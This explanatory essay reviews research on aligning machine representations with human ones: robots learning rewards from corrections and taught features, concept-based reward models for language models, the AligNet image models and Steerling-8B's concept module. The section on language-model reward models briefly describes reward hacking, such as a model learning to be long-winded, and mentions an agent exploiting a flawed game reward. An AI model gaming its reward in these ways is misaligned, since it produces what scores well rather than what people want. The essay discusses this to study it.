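Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and its reward has only one feature, the cup's average height in metres. The weight is −0.5, so the robot keeps the cup low. The planned path crosses a laptop, and the user pushes the arm away from it. The push increases the average distance from the laptop by 25 cm but also raises the cup's average height by 6 cm. With α = 5, the height weight becomes −0.5 + 5 × 0.06 = −0.2. A second push like this makes it 0.1. The robot now prefers to carry the cup high, although the user never expressed a preference about height, and its path still crosses the laptop.

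If the reward also included distance from the laptop, the same push would correctly add 1.25 to the distance weight but still add 0.3 to the height weight. Some robots therefore update only the feature that changed most. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), Bajcsy and colleagues showed that this reduces unintended learning. But it works only if the list of features contains the right one. If that feature is missing, the robot learns a preference that nobody has, whereas a bird classifier with an incomplete list becomes less accurate.

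*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm. The robot's only feature was distance from the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, the robot changed the weight on table distance, although the push was not about that feature, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

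### Checking whether the known features explain the push

The same paper proposes a check. The robot compares the person's actual effort, *u*_H, with the smallest effort, *u*\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

β̂ is the robot's confidence that its features explain the push, *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. In the coffee example, suppose effort is proportional to the distance the arm moves. The push then took a squared effort of 0.25² + 0.06² ≈ 0.066, while lifting the cup straight up by 6 cm would have taken only 0.0036. Someone who cared only about height would not have pushed so hard, so confidence is low and the robot barely changes the height weight.

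In the tilted-cup test, this check greatly reduced the mistaken learning. The robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright, because it had no feature for that.

The check can fail if a known feature changes together with the unknown one. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that coffee stayed away from their bodies. The robot had features for the table and the laptop but none for the person. From one starting position, some paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that did not avoid the laptop lowered that confidence. The X-ray program made the same kind of mistake with drains and collapsed lungs. The researchers expect this to happen more often as robots can represent more possible preferences, because one of them is then more likely to fit a push by accident.

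### Missing features and misplaced ones

Low confidence can also mean that the robot has the right feature but learned it too narrowly. If the laptop was always in the middle of the table when the robot learned "near the laptop", the robot may have learned "near the middle of the table" instead. When the laptop moves and the user pushes the arm away from it, the feature's value is zero before and after the push, so it cannot explain the push. If the robot responded by learning a new feature every time the laptop moved, it would accumulate near-duplicates, and one of them would be more likely to explain a push by accident.

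*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to tell the two problems apart. The robot shifts both the planned path and the corrected path by the distance the laptop has moved, so that they pass the laptop's old position. It then checks whether any of its features would have explained the push there. In a simulated example, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the shifted planned path and 18.6 on the shifted corrected path, while a feature for a nearby vase was zero on both. The laptop feature therefore explains the push, and the robot moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If none of the features explains the push, the robot concludes that one is missing and asks the person to teach it.

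The demonstration used only two objects and two features, and it assumes that each push is about only one feature. The method does not cover features that were wrong from the start because the robot had too little training data. It also provides no way to tell whether low confidence comes from the features or from the person behaving differently than the model of human choice predicts.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

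In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have people teach a robot a missing feature through *feature traces* instead of giving the feature's value in many positions, because people are bad at choosing precise numbers. To teach "close to the laptop", the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe. The robot learns from the trace only that the feature's value falls along the way.

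A neural network φ learns the feature from pairs of positions. For positions *s* and *s*′, its probability that *s* has the higher value is

$$P(s \succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training raises this probability whenever *s* comes earlier than *s*′ in a trace. A trace of 31 positions contains 465 such pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650 comparisons. Another 90 comparisons pair the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other. For these, training pushes the probability towards one half, so that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one.

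In a longer study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had an expert teach six features to a real robot arm. Four traces were enough for height above the table and distance from the laptop, but a feature for passing between two objects took many more. The network had trouble learning from the arm's positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in misleading ways, which can lead a network to learn the wrong feature even with a good teacher.

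Other researchers have changed what people are asked to provide. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* extends traces to cases where objects move. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which of its features the demonstrations have covered poorly, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations of those. This recovered the intended reward better than asking for demonstrations at random. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that its own method did better than traces when features were missing, in tests where a simulated person taught a real robot arm.

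### Whether taught features improve the reward

The 2022 study compared rewards built on taught features with rewards that a network learned from demonstrations, using the raw positions of the arm and objects. In one set of tests, the true reward depended equally on a feature the robot already had and one it lacked. The comparison network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more positions than the traces used to teach the missing feature. With an expert teacher, the rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested.

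Bobu and colleagues also measured behaviour by computing the best path for each of 100 pairs of start and end points under each learned reward, using a planning program, and scoring these paths with the true reward. The taught features led to better paths when one feature had been missing. When the robot started with no features, they helped if the reward depended on two or three features, but not if it depended only on height, which the comparison network could learn by itself.

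The results with beginners were mixed. Twelve people taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When only one feature was missing, rewards that used the beginners' version of it still outperformed the comparison network, even though that network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When beginners taught all the features, the rewards no longer reliably outperformed it. Using a mouse was part of the problem, and people who can move a real arm might do better. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas a user at home would first have to work out what the robot was missing.

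### Measuring the match between human and robot representations

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's representation φ_H:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_s\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(s)-\phi_H(s)\rVert^2-\lambda\,\dim(\phi_R)$$

The sum runs over situations *s*, and *F* is a table of weights. The first term measures how closely weighted sums of the numbers in the robot's representation can reproduce the person's features, much as a linear probe does. The second subtracts a penalty λ for each of those numbers, because irrelevant ones give the robot more chances to learn accidental correlations.

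Suppose a person cares about height and distance from the laptop. Raw coordinates contain both, but they do poorly on the first term because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, and the second term penalises them because there are dozens. A representation of height alone is compact but cannot reproduce distance. A representation of exactly the two features does well on both terms. Nobody can observe φ_H directly, so the experiments use features that the researchers wrote down and measure agreement with that list.

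The comparison covers features that people teach one at a time and embeddings, whose numbers a network learns all at once. An unsupervised embedding learns by compressing the robot's paths and reconstructing them, without human help. For human-supervised embeddings, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show people three paths and ask which two are most similar. Training then minimises

$$\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+m,\;0\big)$$

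where *A* and *P* are the two similar paths, *N* is the odd one out, *d* is the squared distance between embeddings and *m* is a margin. If *d*(*A*,*P*) is 3, *d*(*A*,*N*) is 2 and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. It reaches zero once *N* is farther from *A* than *P* is by at least the margin. Two paths can look very different and still count as similar, for example because both keep the cup low and away from the laptop.

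| Robot's representation | Match with the person's features, compared with no imposed structure |
|---|---|
| Features taught by an expert | Much better, with about a third of the error |
| Noisy features taught in a simulator | About the same |
| Unsupervised embedding | Better if it separates the right features, otherwise the same or worse |
| Human-supervised embedding, enough answers | Better, and usually better than the unsupervised embedding |
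| Human-supervised embedding, too few answers | Worse |

The last row shows that human input can do harm. For a simulated robot arm whose paths each consist of 2,037 numbers, an embedding trained on 100 similarity answers predicted preferences no better than chance. With 1,000 answers, it beat every alternative. The researchers froze this embedding before learning the reward, so the reward model could not recover anything the embedding had failed to capture, whereas a robot with raw inputs and no human help still has all the information.

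Embeddings trained on people's preferences between paths, instead of on similarity, often did worse than a network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these embeddings had learned features that only correlated with the preferences in training. The comparison with "no imposed structure" is less certain for embeddings than for taught features, because *SIRL* lists random and preference-trained networks among its baselines, but not raw input.

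Real people's answers helped less than simulated ones. Ten people gave 100 similarity answers each, and an embedding trained on all the answers recovered two features about twice as well as a random network. It also helped predict the preferences of people whose answers weren't used to train it. But some participants struggled when paths differed in both features, and the researchers had told participants in advance which two features mattered.

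### Reward models for language models

Developers train language models with reward models too. People, or other models, compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that a standard reward model computes one score from features nobody can interpret, which lets the language model exploit accidental correlations. For example, if the preferred responses in the data happened to be long, the language model might learn to be long-winded.

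The 2025 paper *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* computes the score from named concepts instead:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Here *c*ₖ is how strongly response *y* to prompt *x* shows concept *k*, and *w*ₖ is how much that concept matters for this prompt. The formula that compares two positions in a feature trace also converts the rewards of two responses into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

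Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, while response B scores 0.6 and 0.3. For a prompt that asks for one sentence, the weights might be 2 and −1.5. A's reward is then 0.25 and B's is 0.75, so A wins with a probability of 38%. For a prompt that asks for a detailed explanation, the verbosity weight might instead be 1, which makes the rewards 2.5 and 1.5 and A's probability of winning 73%. A robot's weights must also depend on context, since a user may want a mug near the laptop when it is empty and far from it when it is full.

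The model uses ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Each label records which of two responses does better on one concept, so labelling every concept for every pair is expensive. The paper therefore buys the labels that should teach the model most:

$$\text{gain}=H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p_\theta\big]-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p_\theta]\big]$$

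Here *p*_θ is the probability that one plausible version θ of the model gives to a label, *H* is uncertainty in bits, and 𝔼 averages over versions. Suppose one version is 90% sure that response A is more honest and another is 90% sure that B is. Their average is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but each version has only 0.47 bits, so the label is worth 0.53 bits. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero, because they already agree that the pair is too close to call. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.)

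The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from 17 language models. Requesting labels by expected gain raised concept accuracy fastest. A rule adapted from the one Chauhan and colleagues use to choose corrections came second, and choosing the concepts with the most variable predictions helped little. The main text plots these accuracies but doesn't state the final figures. Accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same for every method, even though some produced more accurate concepts. LICORICE's last 4,000 labels in Pong similarly made the concepts more accurate with little gain in performance.

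The concept labels came from a judge based on GPT-4o, not from people, so the "honesty" score reflects that judge's labeling of honesty, including any systematic mistakes. UltraFeedback does not rely on explicit human preference labels either, so the experiment provides little evidence about agreement with people. The list of concepts could also fail in the same way as the robot's. If users preferred answers that admit uncertainty and no concept covered this, training might attribute the preference to "readability" or mix it into another concept's score. Training on preferences and concepts together, as in the paper, allows this to happen.

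The paper does not report training a language model on this reward, so its results cover only predicted preferences, not behaviour. The robot researchers went further and planned paths with their learned rewards, and Delfosse and colleagues trained game agents on rewards built from concepts. A policy can exploit flaws in a reward that a fixed set of examples does not reveal, as when the skiing agent stopped between the flags. Researchers could test whether named concepts prevent this in a language model by training two copies, one on the concept-based reward and one on an ordinary reward model, and having people judge the responses.

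## Image models trained to match human similarity judgements

A list of concepts can leave out something people care about. The robot method SIRL needed no list, because people only said which two of three paths were most alike. AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and academic partners, applies this idea to large image models. People pick the odd one out of three photographs, without having to name a concept such as "animal". If they keep grouping lizards with dogs rather than with ferns, a network trained to match their choices should come to represent animals as a group.

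Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, argue that image models most need training to match human similarity judgements for broad categories. The models capture fine differences, such as those between dog breeds, much better than the difference between animals and plants. One ordinary classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

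### From human choices to ten million triplets

1. People choose the odd one out. The researchers used THINGS, an existing collection of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, which covers 1,854 objects with one photograph each.
2. The researchers fit a teacher to these choices. They start from SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and learn a single linear transformation of its representation. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people disagree with each other enough to limit any model to about 66.7%.
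3. The teacher labels new pictures. The researchers sort the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard training collection, into 500 clusters by the teacher's representation. They then draw ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record how similar the teacher makes each pair.
4. Other models, the students, train to reproduce those similarities.

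The teacher is needed because 1,854 photographs are too few to train a large network on directly. When the researchers trained the students on the photographs alone, the students overfitted and in almost all cases became worse than before at learning ImageNet's categories from one example each.

The similarity *S*ᵢⱼ of two pictures is the dot product of their representations, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* belong together and *k* is the odd one out is

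$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where τ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the similarities. Suppose the pictures show a dog, a lizard and a fern, and τ is 1.

| Pair | Odd one out | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and lizard | Fern | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 |
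| Lizard and fern | Dog | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Dog and fern | Lizard | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The student groups the lizard with the fern. Training changes the student's weights θ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{triplets}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability, *q* is the student's and *B* is the number of triplets in a batch. For the triplet above, the inner sum is 0.42, and it falls to zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second term keeps the weights close to their original values θ₀, so that the student retains what it already knew.

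In step 2, the researchers fitted the teacher to the choices and to estimates of how divided people would be over each triplet, so its probabilities also reflect human doubt.

### Agreement with people, with and without their choices

A student might improve only because it learns from a strong teacher. In the supplement to the paper's preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report a control that skips step 2, so the students copy the original SigLIP. The control uses the same pictures and training objective but no human choices.

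The researchers tested the students against new odd-one-out choices collected from 473 people. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, while fine triplets show three pictures from one category. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model's choice matched the majority choice.

| Student | Coarse: before | Coarse: control | Coarse: AligNet | Fine: before | Fine: control | Fine: AligNet |
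|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, small | 40.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Classifier, medium | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| Classifier, large | 35.5 | 57.8 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| CapPa (trained to write captions) | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| DINOv1 (trained without labels) | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
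| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| Average | 44.5 | 54.7 | 67.5 | 51.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

On coarse triplets, agreement rose by 23 percentage points on average. It rose by 10 points in the control, so the other 13 came from the human choices. On fine triplets, agreement rose by 9 points, and only 3 of those came from the human choices. That makes sense, because people mostly compared very different objects in THINGS.

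A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 61.9% of the coarse triplets, less often than any AligNet model did. The models learned from the pooled choices of thousands of people, so they can predict a majority better than one person does. The models also became less certain on the triplets that people took longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

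Some models hardly needed retraining. With its weights frozen and only a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS choices, the smaller SigLIP reached 68.2% on coarse triplets, almost the same as AligNet. The medium classifier reached only 41.0% this way. SigLIP, which was trained on captions, had apparently already learned the broad categories in a form that a linear transformation could extract, while the classifier had not.

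The control models also differ from the AligNet models in which pictures they represent as similar. For the medium classifier, the researchers selected the 200 pairs of pictures, each from a single category, whose similarities differed most between the AligNet and control versions. The control seemed to separate pictures by superficial features, such as whether they were in colour or black and white. When 49 people rated how similar the two pictures in a pair were in content, their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and −0.12 with the control's. Typical pairs would show a smaller contrast, because the researchers chose these pairs for their large differences.

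*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine AligNet models with their original versions. The AligNet models were better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (57.9% against 48.0%) and activity in a visual area of the brain. Eight of the nine also had representations that shared more structure with those of other models than the original versions' did.

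### One labelled example, new breeds and difficult photographs

Matching human similarity judgements would matter more for alignment if it also improved behaviour on other tasks. In one test, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representation, using one labelled picture per category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy at identifying cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

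Here the control did nearly as well as AligNet. The supplement attributes most of the one-example gains to the SigLIP teacher and the training method. AligNet beat the control in 80 of 110 combinations, so the human choices helped fairly consistently but only a little. Drawing triplets at random instead of from clusters gave clearly worse results.

AligNet also improved accuracy under distribution shift. Accuracy rose for every model on all four BREEDS tests, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

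Muttenthaler and colleagues do not report the control for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is uncertain how much the human choices contributed to those results. They argue indirectly that the choices helped, because on one BREEDS test some students outperformed the original SigLIP, and SigLIP itself improved when trained on the AligNet triplets. Copying SigLIP alone would not obviously produce either result. But a student can sometimes outperform its teacher for other reasons, and running the control would settle the question.

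The benefits were smaller for stronger models and for other kinds of shift. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures of familiar objects. For SigLIP 2, a newer version, AligNet made little difference on the altered versions of ImageNet and sometimes lowered accuracy. None of these tests deliberately pairs each object with a misleading background, as the changed-background test of bottleneck models did, so they provide little evidence on whether AligNet removes a particular shortcut.

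### An earlier prediction about models unlike people

Before AligNet, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, examined whether models whose representations happen to resemble people's learn from fewer examples. The study is mainly of historical interest now, because it compared existing models instead of changing one. But its theory makes the surprising prediction that models with either very high or very low alignment with humans learn better from a few examples than models in between.

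Suppose a teacher can see a new object and describes it to a student through comparisons, such as "closer to a dog than to a fern". If the two represent objects differently, some fraction ε of these comparisons will be false in the student's representation. To place the object among *n* known ones in a space of *d* dimensions, the student needs a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to

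$$\frac{d\log n}{1-H(\varepsilon)}$$

where *H*(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If a tenth of the comparisons are false, each one carries 0.53 bits and the student needs nearly twice as many. If three tenths are false, it needs more than eight times as many, and at one half the comparisons are useless. Beyond one half, learning becomes easier again, just as a listener can learn from a friend who always names the wrong side of a coin. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with fast learning by models that agree with people very often or very rarely.

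Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested how alignment with human similarity judgements relates to learning from few examples. They compared 491 image models, using more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people. The five most aligned models learned best, but the five least aligned also did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-A. When models were grouped by one measure of alignment, the most aligned scored 59.9%, the average group 10.3% and the least aligned 30.9%. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example. It accounted for less when the task used pictures of clothing or handwritten digits, which look different from the photographs people had judged.

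This is weak support for the left side of the U. The theory puts the worst learning at 50% agreement, but the test measured how far each model was from the *average* model. A model near the bottom of the ranking may be unrelated to human judgement rather than opposed to it, and the theory predicts that unrelated models learn badly. The results at the low end may also reflect how particular model families were built. All of the BEiT models, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

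AligNet provides the missing experiment for high alignment by changing a model's alignment and measuring what else changes. Before alignment training, its large classifier scored 34.8% on the THINGS choices, close to chance, and did worst of the three classifiers on BREEDS. After the training, it did best of the three on BREEDS. No student became systematically opposed to human judgement, so AligNet does not test the prediction for such models.

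*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models whose representations better match human brain activity tend to generalise better. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), machines taught 480 people, who learned about as much from a teacher with a 40% error rate whose representations aligned well with theirs as from a poorly aligned teacher that made no errors.

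### No list to complete, but nothing to correct

AligNet avoids the kind of incompleteness that limited the model with 22 bird concepts, because people can base a choice on any property they notice, including ones they could not name. Researchers can also reuse the same human data for every student model, so they do not have to collect more for each new one.

Similarity data also have gaps. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million choices can cover less than half a percent of them. AligNet clearly improved agreement about animals and cars, but not about fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect THINGS contains too few of those objects. The selection of pictures therefore limits what the model can learn, much as a concept list does.

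Training on people's similarity judgements can also teach a model a shortcut. If people without medical training compared chest X-rays, they might well group them by the most visible difference, the presence of a drain. A radiologist asked to label "collapsed lung" would at least be judging the condition itself.

No part of the trained model corresponds by design to a named concept. Rotating all of a network's representations together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the similarities cannot determine which direction stands for "animal". If the model represents a lizard as a plant, a person has no designated "animal" value to inspect or replace. They have to collect more judgements and retrain the model, which may also change how it represents other things. Researchers could use a probe to search for an "animal" direction after training, but they would have to check that the model uses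 it.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* nevertheless suggests that AligNet makes AI less of a "black box". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models, then had 377 people locate the features in new pictures or describe them. People better understood the features of models whose representations followed broad human categories, but agreement with people on fine perceptual detail made no such difference.

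However, Colin and colleagues did not test AligNet models, and their comparison of six models can show only a correlation. Their ranking also fits poorly with the results above. People found the features of a medium-sized classifier easiest to locate and those of DINOv2 hardest, but before AligNet training DINOv2 agreed with people on coarse triplets far more often than such a classifier did. The link may therefore depend on how one measures agreement about broad categories. A direct test would compare the features of one model before and after AligNet training.

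AligNet also gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, although people's judgements depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with AligNet's, gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. People who see the three pictures alongside one of a deer group the two that contain animals and pick the canoe. Born and colleagues let a context picture change which features count towards similarity, which improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, even in models already trained with AligNet. A context picture gives users some influence over the model without any named concepts, but it does not let them correct a mistake about what a picture shows.

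## Steerling-8B, a language model pretrained on labelled concepts

AligNet gives a person no named concept to correct, whereas the startup Guide Labs trained a language model, Steerling-8B, with more than 33,000 named concepts built in from the start. The company released the model in February 2026 and published its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), in June. An expanded version from August, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), adds a model tuned to follow instructions. Almost every figure about Steerling-8B comes from the company.

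Most language models write from left to right, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, is instead a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about.

### Building the Atlas library

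The company found no existing list of concepts broad enough for general text, so it built one, called Atlas.

1. *Tag.* The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens. An existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, attached short tags to each chunk, about 14 million different tags in all.
2. *Group.* A program sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000.
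3. *Name.* Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, such as "Fire behavior and resistance". Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.
4. *Label.* A much smaller model learned from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to assign concepts to text. It then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks.

The researchers also wrote short lists of labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment, which brought the total to 33,732. The alignment list has only eight labels. Science accounts for 38% of the library and medicine for 8%.

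Labels became less accurate at the last step, when the smaller model assigned them. Mistral, which had also written the tags and the names, rated the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, while those the smaller model assigned, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. People who checked samples of 50 chunks gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, but they checked only the earlier labels.

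A separate study tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people reviewed 100 concepts, typically with three people per concept. They saw only the words that are unusually common in chunks with a given label, and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of closely related concepts averaged 2.72 or less. Machine-written names therefore seem good enough for this purpose. But the raters compared names with lists of words, so the study doesn't test whether Steerling-8B's own scores match the names.

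### From a label on a chunk to a score on a token

Each label applies to a whole chunk, while the model scores every concept at every token. To connect the two, the company treats a token's score as the probability that the concept is present there, and computes the probability that it is present at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1-\prod_{t}\big(1-k_{c,t}\big)$$

Here *k*_{c,t} is the score of concept *c* at token *t*, and the product runs over the hidden tokens in the chunk. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the chunk's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The *concept loss* compares this probability with the label. Training raises the scores if the label is present and lowers them if it is absent.

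Chunk labels don't specify which tokens should carry a concept. If each token in a 150-token chunk scores 0.01, the chunk's probability is about 0.78, so the loss is the same whether the model locates the concept precisely or gives every token a small score.

The company also uses the concept loss to measure how well the finished model detects concepts, and reports a value of 0.002. A loss this low does not by itself show good detection, because it is an average over all the concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. The smaller labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in tests. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023, which rounds to the reported value.

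### Three contributions to one token

Just before it chooses a token, a language model has summed up the context in a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. In Steerling-8B this list has 4,096 numbers. A concept module splits it into three parts:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{known}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{discovered}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each known concept *i*, taken from Atlas, has a score *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction *K*ᵢ. The discovered concepts work the same way, with scores *u*ⱼ and directions *U*ⱼ, but they have no labels, and there are three times as many of them. The residual ε is whatever remains after the known and discovered concepts are accounted for.

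The last layer holds a list of weights *W*_y for each possible token *y*. The dot product of these weights with the hidden state is the token's raw score, or logit. Because this step is linear, the logit splits into the same three parts, and each bracket below is one concept's effect on the token at full score:

$$\text{logit}(y)=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

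Suppose the model is filling the gap in "The vet examined the ___" and "dog" is one candidate. For simplicity, assume only one concept of each kind is active.

| Part | Concept score | Effect on "dog" at full score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "veterinary care" | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Residual | – | – | −0.5 |
| Logit | | | 3.0 |

If the only other candidate is "car", with a logit of 2.0, "dog" has a probability of 73%. Setting "veterinary care" to 0 while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the logit of "dog" by exactly 2.0. If the concept does not affect the logit of "car", the probability of "dog" falls to 27%. In the real model, up to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token.

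### Keeping the concepts in use

The three-way split could be useless if the residual did all the work, so the training loss has three terms besides the one for predicting hidden tokens:

$$L=L_{\text{tokens}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{indep}}$$

The second term is the concept loss. The third trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of *h* that the correct known concepts would leave out, which shrinks the residual. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts to keep them from duplicating each other. It removes only linear correlation, so the two parts can still share information, as with concept whitening.

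Training also randomly switched off parts of the residual (dropout) to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. The dropout rate was 10% during the main training on 1.2 trillion tokens and 30% in a second stage of 150 billion tokens.

Finally, the program sometimes replaced the predicted known part with one computed from the labels. This limited leakage, because the last layer could not use information hidden in scores that had been overwritten. The program did this every time at first, half the time by the end of the main training, and never by the end of the second stage, so the model trained for a period without this limit on leakage.

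### How much passes through the named concepts

To measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the three contributions and compute the share that isn't residual. In the example, this is (2.0 + 1.5) / (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5), or 87.5%. For Steerling-8B after its second stage, the average share was 87.6%.

The 87.6% figure combines known and discovered concepts, so the known concepts could supply most of it or very little. The difference matters to someone who wants to read or correct the model. The discovered concepts have no names and are trained to capture whatever the known concepts leave out. For a human reader, they are a side channel, like the unlabelled units in the bird models.

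Ignoring signs can also exaggerate the role of concepts. If the known part contributes +10, the discovered part −10 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 95%, although they cancel out and the residual determines the logit.

A more direct test would remove the discovered part and the residual and count how often the model still predicts the same token, as Debot and Marra did with side channels in smaller models. The company did something similar when it trained a model of about 1 billion parameters without a residual. Performance fell enough that the company kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

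### An exact sum with an opaque source

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but the formulas don't support this. The residual is defined as *h* minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to *h*, whatever the concept scores are. When the model is in use and nobody edits a concept, the last layer receives the same numbers it would without the module. In Koh and colleagues' bottleneck, by contrast, only the concept values reach the part that computes the answer.

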